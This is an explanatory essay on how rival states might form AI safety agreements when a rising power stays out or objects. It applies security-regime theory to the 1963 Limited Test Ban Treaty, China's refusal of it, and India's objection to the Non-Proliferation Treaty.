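# AI safety agreements between rival states when a rising power is left out or objects

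## What a security regime is and how an outside power can affect one

Rival governments sometimes agree to limit a technology they both consider dangerous, often without including a rising third state. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that it and China would open an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. India, the European Union and the other powers with AI ambitions did not take part in those talks.

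Three months earlier, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, had seen little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. He described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. A warning line leaves most of this unchanged, since it doesn't oblige either government to restrain itself. International relations scholars have long studied how rivals get from such a line to actual restraint, and how a rising power affects them. A rising power is a state whose relevant capability is growing so fast that today's ranking may not hold. Much of the vocabulary comes from American political scientists who wrote during the nuclear arms race, in the late 1970s and 1980s.

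### Regimes and security regimes

Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about fact, causation and right conduct. Norms set out rights and obligations, rules require or forbid particular acts, and procedures determine how members make joint decisions. An AI regime might start from the principle that a model its makers cannot control endangers them as much as their rivals. The norm would then be that no government should let its companies build one. A rule might cap the computing power used in training, and a procedure would determine who revises the cap.

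A regime is more than a single agreement. Krasner, following the political scientist Robert Keohane, treats agreements as ad hoc and often one-off, and regimes as the framework that makes agreements easier to reach. Members of a regime also give up short-run advantages for its sake. In the Korean War, the combatants observed certain limits, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Robert Jervis of Columbia University did not consider this a regime, because each side kept to the limits only while they suited it.

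Jervis applied the idea to military affairs in a 1982 article, *Security Regimes*. He defined a security regime as the principles, rules and norms that let states restrain themselves "in the belief that others will reciprocate" (quoted by Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler in H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis*, 2022). A state that holds back because it lacks money or engineers is not taking part in a security regime.

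Krasner argues that a regime survives changes to its rules as long as its members keep its norms. If they abandon the norms, the regime disappears or another replaces it. In one of his examples, industrialized states granted poorer countries special trade terms and described them as a temporary exception that would end as those countries grew richer. Representatives of the developing world saw the terms as the beginning of a different order, with redistribution as its basic norm. Objections to a safety agreement can also concern either its rules or its norms. A government that thinks a cap is too low wants different rules, but one that thinks the founders have reserved a technology for themselves rejects the norm, and adjusting the cap will not satisfy it.

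### Jervis's four conditions

Jervis thought security regimes were rare because states compete more over security than over trade, mistakes in security are harder to survive, and governments find it difficult to judge how much security they have or need. His main example was the Concert of Europe, through which Britain, Austria, Prussia, Russia and, from 1818, defeated France managed their disputes after the Napoleonic Wars. Under the Concert, the powers still followed their own interests, but took a broader and longer view of them than usual. In the 1982 article, Jervis named four conditions for a security regime to form.

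The great powers must want a security regime. Each has to prefer a regulated environment to one where every state acts alone, which means each must be reasonably satisfied with the status quo or with the changes it can get without all-out war. In AI, the leading states would have to prefer limited competition to open competition, and the state in second place would have to tolerate that position for a while. This is hardest for a rising power, because it expects its rank to improve, so freezing the current ranking would hurt it more than the others.

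Each power must also believe that the others value mutual security and cooperation as it does. Washington would have to believe that Beijing fears losing control of a powerful system and is not using safety talk to slow a competitor. Beijing would have to believe the same of Washington while American export controls keep advanced chips out of China. In the H-Diplo tribute, Booth and Wheeler stress that Jervis saw much room for misperception here, because weapons and strategies that one side regards as defensive can look offensive to the other. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is especially ambiguous, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's.

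The regime also cannot form if even one major power believes that expansion is the best route to security. A power can believe this without being greedy. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) attributed part of Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia to its wish for supplies that would keep flowing in wartime. The closest equivalent in AI is the belief that the best route to security is to be first to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. If one leading government firmly believes this, the regime cannot form, whatever the others prefer.

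Finally, states must see both war and the pursuit of security on their own as damaging. In 1815, after more than twenty years of fighting, they already did. The worst harms of an AI race are still forecasts, and a state in the race would have to expect harm to itself as well as to the world. Jervis added that a shared wish to avoid catastrophe is not enough when restraint by one side alone would avert it, because the other side can then exploit that restraint.

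The four conditions rest heavily on one case, the Concert of Europe, and are best taken as a checklist of what can go wrong. Humphreys points out in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics* that Jervis, in a later article (1985), made a major war against a would-be hegemon a precondition of any concert. Read literally, that rules out a concert meant to prevent such a war, which is what an AI agreement would be. Dan Lindley, who counts over a dozen proposals for new arrangements modeled on the Concert, notes that scholars still dispute fundamental questions about the original. Jervis himself thought the Concert may have undermined itself, because it controlled the risk of war without building lasting institutions or loyalties above the state.

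### How states come to expect restraint

Even governments that meet all four conditions face what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but Germany knew that the same navy could raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony, whatever the British intended. No world government can guarantee good behavior, so each side must guess what the other will do.

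Kenneth Oye sorted such situations using a few simple games in his 1985 essay *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. The games work as follows when two governments each choose between restraint and racing in AI.

| Game | How each government ranks the outcomes, best first | Prospect for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Both restrain; it races alone; both race; it restrains alone | Good, if each trusts the other to hold back |
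| Prisoners' Dilemma | It races alone; both restrain; both race; it restrains alone | Poor in a single round, better if the rounds continue |
| Chicken | It races alone; both restrain; it restrains alone; both race | Uncertain, since each hopes that the other will give way |
| Deadlock | At least one government ranks "both race" above "both restrain" | None |

Deadlock, where the parties have no common interest in cooperating, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Oye passes on a colleague's advice that analysts who see a conflict should check whether the parties have any common interest before asking why they failed to act on it. A rising power may refuse an AI agreement because it mistrusts the founders, in which case better information could change its mind. It may also prefer racing to an agreement, which would be deadlock.

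In the other games the outcome depends on how much each government stands to lose. Jervis held that the strongest force behind the security dilemma is how much a state would lose if it showed restraint and its rival did not. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait and see. After 1815 Britain, an island with stable politics, took a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, with strong powers on every side, wanted to police its neighbors. Americans disagreed over the same question when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country was safe enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Governments that expect superintelligence to be decisive will reason as the crash program's advocates did.

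Repetition can make restraint the better choice. Suppose that a state earns 5 points in any round in which it races while the other restrains, 3 when both restrain and 1 when both race. Cheating then gains it 2 points immediately, but if the other side responds by racing in every later round, the cheater loses 2 points in each of them. If a government values a point in the next round at *d* times a point now, these later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so restraint is at least as good as cheating when *d* is one half or more. The numbers are arbitrary, but in general governments restrain themselves when they give enough weight to the future. A government that expects the contest to end soon, with one side permanently ahead, has few later losses to weigh against the gain from cheating.

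Reciprocity is the habit that grows out of repeated dealings. According to Krasner, states that accept it make a sacrifice now, expecting others to return it later, even when others have no specific obligation to do so. Oye mentions the best-known reciprocal strategy, Tit-for-Tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move. He also cites work on dividing a large exchange into many small ones, so that each side risks little at any step and has a reason to continue.

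None of this works unless a government can tell cooperation from cheating, which Oye treats as a condition of effective reciprocity. Otherwise, it cannot respond to violations it misses and may respond to ones that never happened. Agreements therefore need verification, which is how parties check that others are complying.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that inspection must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it exposes the inspected state to attack. Sometimes no arrangement does both, and two states keep arming even though both would gain from a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great-power competition between the world wars and in the military rivalry of the Cold War. The trade-off may be severe for AI, because an inspector who can confirm what a data center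 is training may also learn what military work it does and where a saboteur should strike. An outside power makes this problem worse, because the members open themselves to inspection while it does not.

### The objection that regimes only mirror power

Many scholars of international relations would say this attention to rules is misplaced. Susan Strange, whose essay appeared alongside Krasner's in 1982, argued that so-called regimes are easily upset when bargaining power or perceptions of national interest shift. Kenneth Waltz, the leading structural realist, explained state behavior by the distribution of power. According to Krasner, Waltz saw regimes as only one small step removed from the capabilities that sustain them. If they are right, a rising power will undo an AI agreement just by growing stronger, because the agreement will last only about as long as the ranking of states that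 produced it.

Krasner and most of the other contributors conceded much of this. They accepted that states are self-interested and claimed only that regimes can matter where states acting separately end up worse off than they need to be, as in the Prisoners' Dilemma. Regimes have no effect where each state cares only about its lead over the others, and Krasner cites Jervis's view that security is closer to that condition than most economic issues are.

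Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that keeping a regime is easier than creating one. An existing regime supplies information and makes further agreements easier to reach, so its members may have reasons to keep it after the balance of power that produced it has gone. On this view, the timing of an agreement matters a great deal, because rules that states could not negotiate after a rising power has gained strength may survive that change if they are already in place. Keohane developed the argument mainly for economic cooperation, though, where a member that misjudges its partners loses money and usually gets another chance.

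Jervis took a position between realists and neoliberals. In *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, he argued that they disagree about how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states seek security, rather than about how much conflict there is. He did not consider US-Soviet relations a security regime, even during détente, because he thought their rules followed too directly from power and interest. Joseph Nye disagreed in 1987. According to the H-Diplo tribute, he held that a regime did govern some parts of the relationship, notably strategic arms control and nuclear proliferation. A later survey of the field, *Integrating theories of international regimes*, lists nuclear non-proliferation as a security regime.

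The evidence that could settle the dispute matters more than the label. Restraint is consistent with both views while it suits every party, but it would count against Strange and Waltz if it continued after a new power had changed the parties' calculations. Cases with a rising outsider are the place to look for such evidence.

### Four ways to end up outside, or in the way

An outsider is a state that an agreement does not bind. An objection is a state's declared opposition to an agreement, whether the state is outside it or taking part in the negotiation. Not every outsider objects, and some states sign an agreement after objecting to it.

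Founders exclude a state by not inviting it or by setting terms it cannot meet. If an excluded state does not object to the norm itself, the founders can still let it in later, as the victors of 1815 did with France in 1818. A refusal by an invited state is more discouraging, because that state has seen the terms and judged them worse than keeping its freedom of action. The founders must then improve the offer, make staying out less attractive, or go ahead without it.

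A state can also block a regime's decisions from inside. Under a consensus rule, any participant, even a weak one, can stop a decision. The others then have to offer it something in return for its consent or take the matter to a forum where it has no veto and becomes an outsider.

A state can also join a regime and later leave it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934, and its obligations ended at the close of 1936. Jervis quotes the British politician Ramsay MacDonald, who told the Japanese while explaining British naval policy between the wars that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." MacDonald may well have meant it, but Jervis remarks that the difficulty lay in the consequences of British policy rather than in British wishes. A departure can hurt the remaining members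 more than a refusal at the outset would have, because they have held back in the meantime and the departing state keeps what it learned from inspections.

### Capability, leverage and the minimal coalition

An outsider matters to an agreement through its own capability and through its leverage over a member.

Capability means how much of the restricted activity the outsider can carry out by itself. If it can train frontier models while the members hold back, it makes their restraint riskier, however much they trust each other. For example, a third country's capability could lead the United States and China to decline to slow down, even if each were certain of the other's good faith. A state that is far behind and will stay there for a decade can denounce an agreement without changing what the members risk.

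An outside power with leverage can make a member less willing to stay in the regime. An ally may threaten to withdraw cooperation on another issue. A supplier of chips, energy or minerals can make compliance expensive, and a country with spare electricity and light regulation can host companies that want to avoid the rules. A state may have a great deal of leverage even if it has no frontier models of its own, and a strong AI power may have very little if it is on poor terms with every member.

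Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, examined how many participants an agreement needs in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). He considered people who would all be better off under common restraint, although each would rather be the exception, and looked for the smallest group that gains by restraining itself even if everyone else carries on as before. For states, this group is the minimal coalition. Its members may resent the free riders, but they are still better off than they would be with no agreement.

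Schelling's simplest version treats all participants as alike, so that only their number counts. States differ enormously in AI capability, so which states join matters more than how many. Two could be enough if they held nearly all of the relevant capability, while fifty without either of those two might achieve nothing. Small groups are also easier to assemble. Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, judged cooperation in small groups, together with unilateral efforts, far more likely than a regime on the nuclear model. Her subject was the use of AI in national security decisions, which is narrower than the development of frontier models. Oye notes that when states reduce the number of parties to get a bargain, they usually reduce what the bargain can achieve.

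The threshold also rises as an outsider's capability grows, because members gain less from the same restraint. A coalition that was large enough when it signed can become too small even if every member follows the rules.

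## The 1963 test ban and China's refusal

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. China, then about a year away from its first bomb, denounced the treaty as a plot against it, never signed, and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. The three original signatories still kept to their ban on atmospheric tests.

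### Five years of argument about inspections

Public fear of radioactive fallout pushed the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to negotiate. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. In 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. By 1958 all three governments were willing to discuss a comprehensive ban, which would also cover underground tests.

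Underground tests were hard to verify because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The three powers suspended testing that autumn and opened formal talks on 31 October.

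The Soviet delegation at first wanted what amounted to a veto over each inspection. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested a fixed number of visits instead, which made a veto unnecessary but started a dispute over the number. Meanwhile, American scientists had announced that earthquakes and underground tests were harder to tell apart than the Geneva experts had believed. The Soviet side was right to challenge the new figures, because the US Air Force had badly overestimated the number of small earthquakes on Soviet territory. The work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake.

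The two sides came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, but lost the chance when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory on 1 May. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

By early 1963 the remaining gap looked small. The United States had reduced its demand from about twenty inspections a year to between eight and ten, and President John F. Kennedy had authorized his negotiator to settle for five. Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty, because the sides also disagreed about what inspectors could do. Kennedy's predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.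 Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found his country in a relatively weak position. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between proving compliance and exposing a state to its rival.

### Three environments instead of four

Both sides had proposed partial test bans in the years before the 1963 treaty. Eisenhower proposed a ban confined to the atmosphere in April 1959, but the Soviet Union turned it down. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed its own version, with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests and no inspection, which the Western powers rejected early in 1962. That August, the United States and Britain proposed a draft covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and the Soviet Union rejected that too.

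The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager for an agreement. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech, which Khrushchev praised warmly. On 2 July Khrushchev said in East Berlin that he would accept a ban in the three environments. He received the American envoy, W. Averell Harriman, and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, at the Kremlin on 15 July.

In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported that Khrushchev began by withdrawing even his earlier offer of two or three inspections. Khrushchev compared American assurances about espionage to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman replied that the United States would prefer a comprehensive ban but would accept a ban limited to three environments, without inspection. This exchange settled the main question in one afternoon. The negotiators initialed a text on 25 July,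 and the foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. It entered into force on 10 October, after the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The negotiators dropped inspections because each government could monitor for tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater with its own instruments. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost at once. In 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised President Kennedy that under an atmospheric ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The treaty does forbid underground explosions that send radioactive debris across a border, but it sets up no system for verifying compliance.

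Underground testing continued under the treaty. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons, because it made underground tests routine. At the meeting on 15 July, Khrushchev had said that both sides had already tested enough to keep building weapons, so the treaty would stop the contamination of the air but not the arms race. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who in April had called for tests in all environments, approved the treaty on conditions. Until 1993, one program kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric testing, at a total cost of between $1.6 billion and $3 billion.

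The founders described the treaty as a step toward a full ban, but each kept a veto over amendments. Under the treaty text in The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations* (1963), an amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all three founders. In 1988, six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending the ban to underground tests. The United States told a 1991 conference on the proposal that it would block any such amendment, according to the State Department narrative *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

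### What the founders wanted to do about China

China was at the center of Kennedy's thinking about the test ban, though he also cared about fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons in general. In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the treaty talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb, according to declassified records (Burr and Richelson, 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). Harriman wrote to him the next day that Washington and Moscow together could compel China to stop, by threatening to destroy its nuclear facilities if necessary.

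That spring the Joint Chiefs studied options ranging from propaganda to blockade, sabotage, air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They thought overt force unrealistic, because China might not comply with a treaty it signed under duress, but they judged that Soviet cooperation would improve the odds of success. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, write that the Chiefs underestimated the split between Moscow and Beijing and so overestimated Soviet influence over China. When Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, raised China with the Soviet ambassador in May, the ambassador refused to discuss it. He complained instead about the multilateral force, a planned NATO missile fleet that would have given West Germany a part in nuclear decisions. Kennedy wondered aloud about giving up the fleet in return for Soviet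 help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected.

Kennedy tried once more on 15 July, when he instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program himself or accept American action against it. The attempt failed. When Harriman brought up China at the first meeting, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was and suggested that Harriman go to Peking, if he could get a visa. Khrushchev also told him that nuclear weapons would make the Chinese "more restrained", since the countries without them shouted the loudest.

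Khrushchev did seem willing to isolate China diplomatically. On 18 July, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev wanted a treaty at that moment because he was fighting Beijing for leadership of the communist movement and could not bring China into the ban. In Harriman's view, Khrushchev would sign up as many countries as possible and leave China alone in refusing, on an issue that mattered greatly to the poorer countries Moscow and Beijing were both courting. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join, after which pressure from the developing world, especially Africa, would be extremely strong.

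Harriman called his theory "too nebulous to accept" and did not let it affect his tactics. Other American records give it some support. The wife of the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the US ambassador at a reception that the treaty would be a way to call Beijing to account when China first tested a nuclear weapon. The CIA also listed opposition to China among Khrushchev's motives, along with non-proliferation and calmer relations in Europe. All of this comes from Americans reporting or interpreting what Soviet officials said, but it fits Khrushchev's conduct. He had much to gain from embarrassing China, but helping the United States attack it would have badly damaged his standing among communists everywhere.

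France complicated matters further because the United States, like the Soviet Union, had a difficult partner outside the treaty. The Soviet draft named France as a party, and Khrushchev dropped that provision only after Harriman agreed that French membership was important and should follow later. Burr and Richelson argue that Khrushchev could not agree to isolate Beijing while France held out. According to the notes to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, Washington instructed Harriman on 23 July to warn that if the Soviet side made a statement about France, the United States would have to make a similar one about China.

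American officials wanted a withdrawal clause in case China tested extensively, and Harriman brought a draft that tied withdrawal to nuclear explosions. Gromyko refused any mention of explosions, possibly because it would imply that Washington was pressing Moscow to deal with China. They agreed that a country could leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject endangered its supreme interests. The Americans could apply this wording to Chinese tests and the Soviets to French ones.

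### China's charge and the American denial

China attacked the treaty as soon as the founders agreed on it. According to Time that August, Beijing said that Soviet leaders had compromised with the United States "to maintain a monopoly of nuclear weapons" and to dominate the socialist countries. It also accused Khrushchev of breaking a promise in 1959 to help China build a bomb. Moscow did break this promise. Burr and Richelson date the collapse of Soviet nuclear aid to June 1959 and note that Moscow never delivered the sample bomb it had promised.

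Peking Radio claimed that the treaty was an attempt "to bind China hand and foot". NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported that a State Department spokesman rejected the charge on 15 August. He called the treaty international cooperation for peace, "not collusion against anyone", and said that Washington and Moscow had no specific agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

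The spokesman was right that the superpowers had made no such agreement, and the declassified record contains no joint plan against China. His larger claim is much harder to defend, because Beijing was largely right about what Washington wanted. Kennedy had named the Chinese program as his main reason for negotiating, and his envoy had just asked Khrushchev about joint action against it.

The treaty is open to every state, so China stayed out by choice. But the founders had a long head start, with 331 American and 221 Soviet atmospheric tests before they signed, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington. Harriman told Khrushchev that no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere, implying that the ban would keep newcomers out. American intelligence decided within a year that he was wrong about the need for atmospheric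 tests. In Krasner's terms, Beijing objected to the norm rather than the rules, so changing the list of environments where tests were banned would not have satisfied it.

Few governments followed China, and more than a hundred countries eventually signed. Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam said they would not sign, while several of China's neighbors, including Nepal, Cambodia and Indonesia, were slow to commit for fear of angering it. France refused for its own reasons. Kennedy hinted at American help that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but President Charles de Gaulle answered that conditions on the use of French weapons would be incompatible with sovereignty.

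### China's tests and its later commitments

The treaty did not slow China down. Kennedy's advisers had hoped world opinion would do so, and the US disarmament agency had predicted that a ban might lead China and France to stop testing early. Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, was more accurate in October 1962, when he wrote that China would continue and that Moscow lacked the leverage to dissuade it.

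The United States continued to plan for an attack after the Moscow talks. On 31 July 1963 the Pentagon asked for a plan to bomb the Chinese facilities. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with the son of Taiwan's leader, though Kennedy doubted that the aircraft would get through. By September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American strike but still saw possibilities for joint action with Moscow, which remained uninterested. China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

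France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974, also without signing. Both countries thus came to follow the main rule of a treaty they had rejected, although China took seventeen years to do so. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, which bans underground tests as well. As of 2013, neither China nor the United States had ratified it.

### Was China too weak, or did the treaty require too little?

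China's objection may have failed simply because China was weak. In 1963 it had no bomb and no Soviet help, and only three small communist states had joined it in refusing the treaty. In October, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese nuclear force would not change the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future. American forces could reach China, but Chinese forces could not reach the United States. On this view, the treaty's founders could safely ignore Beijing even after it tested its first bomb in 1964.

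The treaty also survived the refusal of France, which weakness doesn't explain, since France already had the bomb. Kennedy took China seriously too, and one adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be perhaps the worst event of the decade. If the treaty had depended on Chinese weakness, China's continued testing should have strained it. But no founder withdrew in those years, although American officials had wanted a withdrawal clause largely because of China.

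Alternatively, the treaty may have held because it required so little. The same governments, with the same suspicions, had failed for five years to agree on a comprehensive ban, then agreed on a limited one in ten days. Their behavior after 1963 also suggests that they kept the parts that were easy to keep. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders. Canada detected particles on its side after an American test in December 1970. Soviet tests leaked regularly, and Moscow usually denied it. Washington and Moscow mostly kept their complaints private, under what an American diplomat called a "gentlemen's agreement". The Pentagon also gathered data on weapons effects from French atmospheric tests, although State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part in them.

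The restraint had some value. The superpowers gave up a kind of test that they had carried out more than 550 times, and underground tests cost more. They also kept to the ban after a new nuclear power appeared, which is more than Strange or Waltz would lead one to expect. But this is modest evidence against Strange and Waltz, because neither superpower had to stop developing weapons.

Before the treaty was signed, American leaders expected a Chinese test to end a test ban. Rusk told Japan's foreign minister in December 1962 that a Chinese test would "destroy" a test ban treaty. In June 1963 Kennedy told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the United States would have to resume testing once China had tested. Both men spoke while the United States was still seeking a comprehensive ban, under which resuming tests would have meant leaving the treaty. The limited treaty allowed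 underground tests, which the United States was already conducting when China exploded its first device, so it could keep testing without leaving.

The treaty therefore survived more because it restricted its members so little than because China was weak, though the two reasons are connected. The less an agreement restricts its members, the stronger an outsider can become before they feel compelled to quit. Rusk and Kennedy may have been too pessimistic. A comprehensive ban might have survived a Chinese test if Johnson's calmer assessment had prevailed in Washington, but the founders never signed one, so we cannot know.

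## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and India's objection

The Limited Test Ban Treaty applied the same rule to every member. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, has one set of rules for states that had already tested nuclear weapons and another for everyone else. The founders had reserved a place for China among the nuclear powers, but China stayed out of this treaty too. They offered India only non-nuclear status. India refused to sign, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power in 1998.

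### The bargain of 1968

Ireland and other states had been calling for a non-proliferation treaty since the 1950s. According to Gibbons (2021), the United States and the Soviet Union took longer to realize how dangerous widespread proliferation would be for them, and began drafting one only in the mid-1960s.

Under the treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which first tested in October 1964. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member commits to negotiating in good faith on disarmament. Scholars often call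 this exchange a grand bargain. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015) describes a credible move toward disarmament as part of what the nuclear-weapon states owe the others.

The drafters chose a date in the past so that no state could gain the treaty's special rights by testing a nuclear weapon. This removed an incentive to test, but it also meant that a state without those rights could never gain them.

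### India's case against the treaty

India had wanted a non-proliferation treaty, and in November 1965 it and seven other non-aligned states sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that called for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between the nuclear powers and all other states. In 1968 India judged that the treaty's text lacked this balance, and Indian governments have called the treaty discriminatory ever since.

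India's first objection is that the treaty ranks states by the date of their earliest nuclear test, regardless of how they have behaved or what threats they face. It therefore ranked China, which had denounced the 1963 test ban and was still testing in the atmosphere, above India, which had signed the ban within days.

The treaty also gives the two ranks unequal duties. Non-nuclear members give up the weapons at once and under inspection, along with "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig harbors and canals. The nuclear-weapon states may keep and even enlarge their arsenals, and their promise to negotiate disarmament has no deadline. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, writes that the two superpowers never kept this promise. They made deep cuts after the Cold War, but neither has come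 close to giving up its weapons.

The treaty's text supports India's argument up to this point. To conclude that the treaty is unjust, India also needs the premise that a permanent inequality requires a reason the disadvantaged could accept. Having tested early is hardly such a reason. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Defenders of the treaty can answer that the five recognized nuclear states would not have signed a treaty that disarmed them, so the realistic alternative was no treaty. On this view, the cutoff date was never meant to reward anyone.

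India's remaining premise concerns its own safety. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later, and the treaty gave India no guarantee against a Chinese attack. The treaty's unfairness was a reason only to stay out or to demand that everyone disarm, but the threat from China could be a reason to build a bomb even if the treaty had been fair.

The usual reply is that more nuclear states would make everyone less safe, including India, because each new arsenal adds to the risk of accident or war and gives neighbors a reason to want their own. On this view, India could be right about the unfairness and still be better off inside the treaty. The argument is strong in the case of Pakistan, because India had larger conventional forces and lost much of that advantage once both countries had the bomb. Pakistan began its weapons program in 1972, after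 losing a war to India, and tested in 1998 within three weeks of India's tests that year. The argument is much weaker in the case of China, which would have kept its weapons whether or not India signed.

Waltz rejected the reply altogether. He thought nuclear weapons made states cautious and suggested that "more may be better" (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). Macdonald argues that if the weapons keep the peace, it is hard to explain why the superpowers went to such lengths to stop other states from getting them.

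### Why two rivals enforced the same rule

Before 2015, scholars mostly explained the treaty either as a grand bargain, which states joined because they gained from it, or as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed their terms on the weak. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues from a game-theoretic model that the regime needed both the bargain and the cartel.

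If Washington lets its friends have nuclear weapons while opposing them for everyone else, Moscow will do the same for its own friends. The gains roughly cancel out, and both superpowers lose influence over allies that no longer need their protection. Coe made this argument in a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on *Stopping the Bomb*, a study of American policy by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. In Oye's terms this is a Prisoners' Dilemma, because each superpower can strengthen its side by letting its friends arm, but both are worse off if both do so. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a bomb. France and China also showed both superpowers how difficult a nuclear-armed ally could be.

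Neither superpower could safely enforce the rule alone. Punishing a would-be nuclear state also hurts the punisher, and a rival that doesn't join in can befriend the punished state. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that the two acted together. They call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and pursued it at the expense of particular states. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes American and Soviet officials sharing sensitive intelligence and backing each other so often that non-nuclear states complained of "superpower collusion". According to NTI, the superpowers worked together in the late 1970s to prevent a South African nuclear test, even though Soviet allies were intervening militarily in the Horn of Africa.

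But even the two superpowers cannot coerce the whole world. Enforcement is practical only if most states comply willingly, which they will do if they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. Even these states need some assurance that their neighbors will not arm while they hold back, and the superpowers provide it by dealing with the few states that want the bomb regardless. Willing compliance and enforcement depend on each other, and if either weakened badly, the other probably would too.

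To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. If the superpowers were colluding, both should have opposed such states, including their own friends. The data supported these predictions. In Coe's later summary, the United States opposed proliferation to every state after the mid-1960s, even to some that never sought weapons but seemed interested or capable. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. This conclusion is less certain because it follows from their theory, and superpower opposition alone does not establish how many states would otherwise have built a bomb. More than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today.

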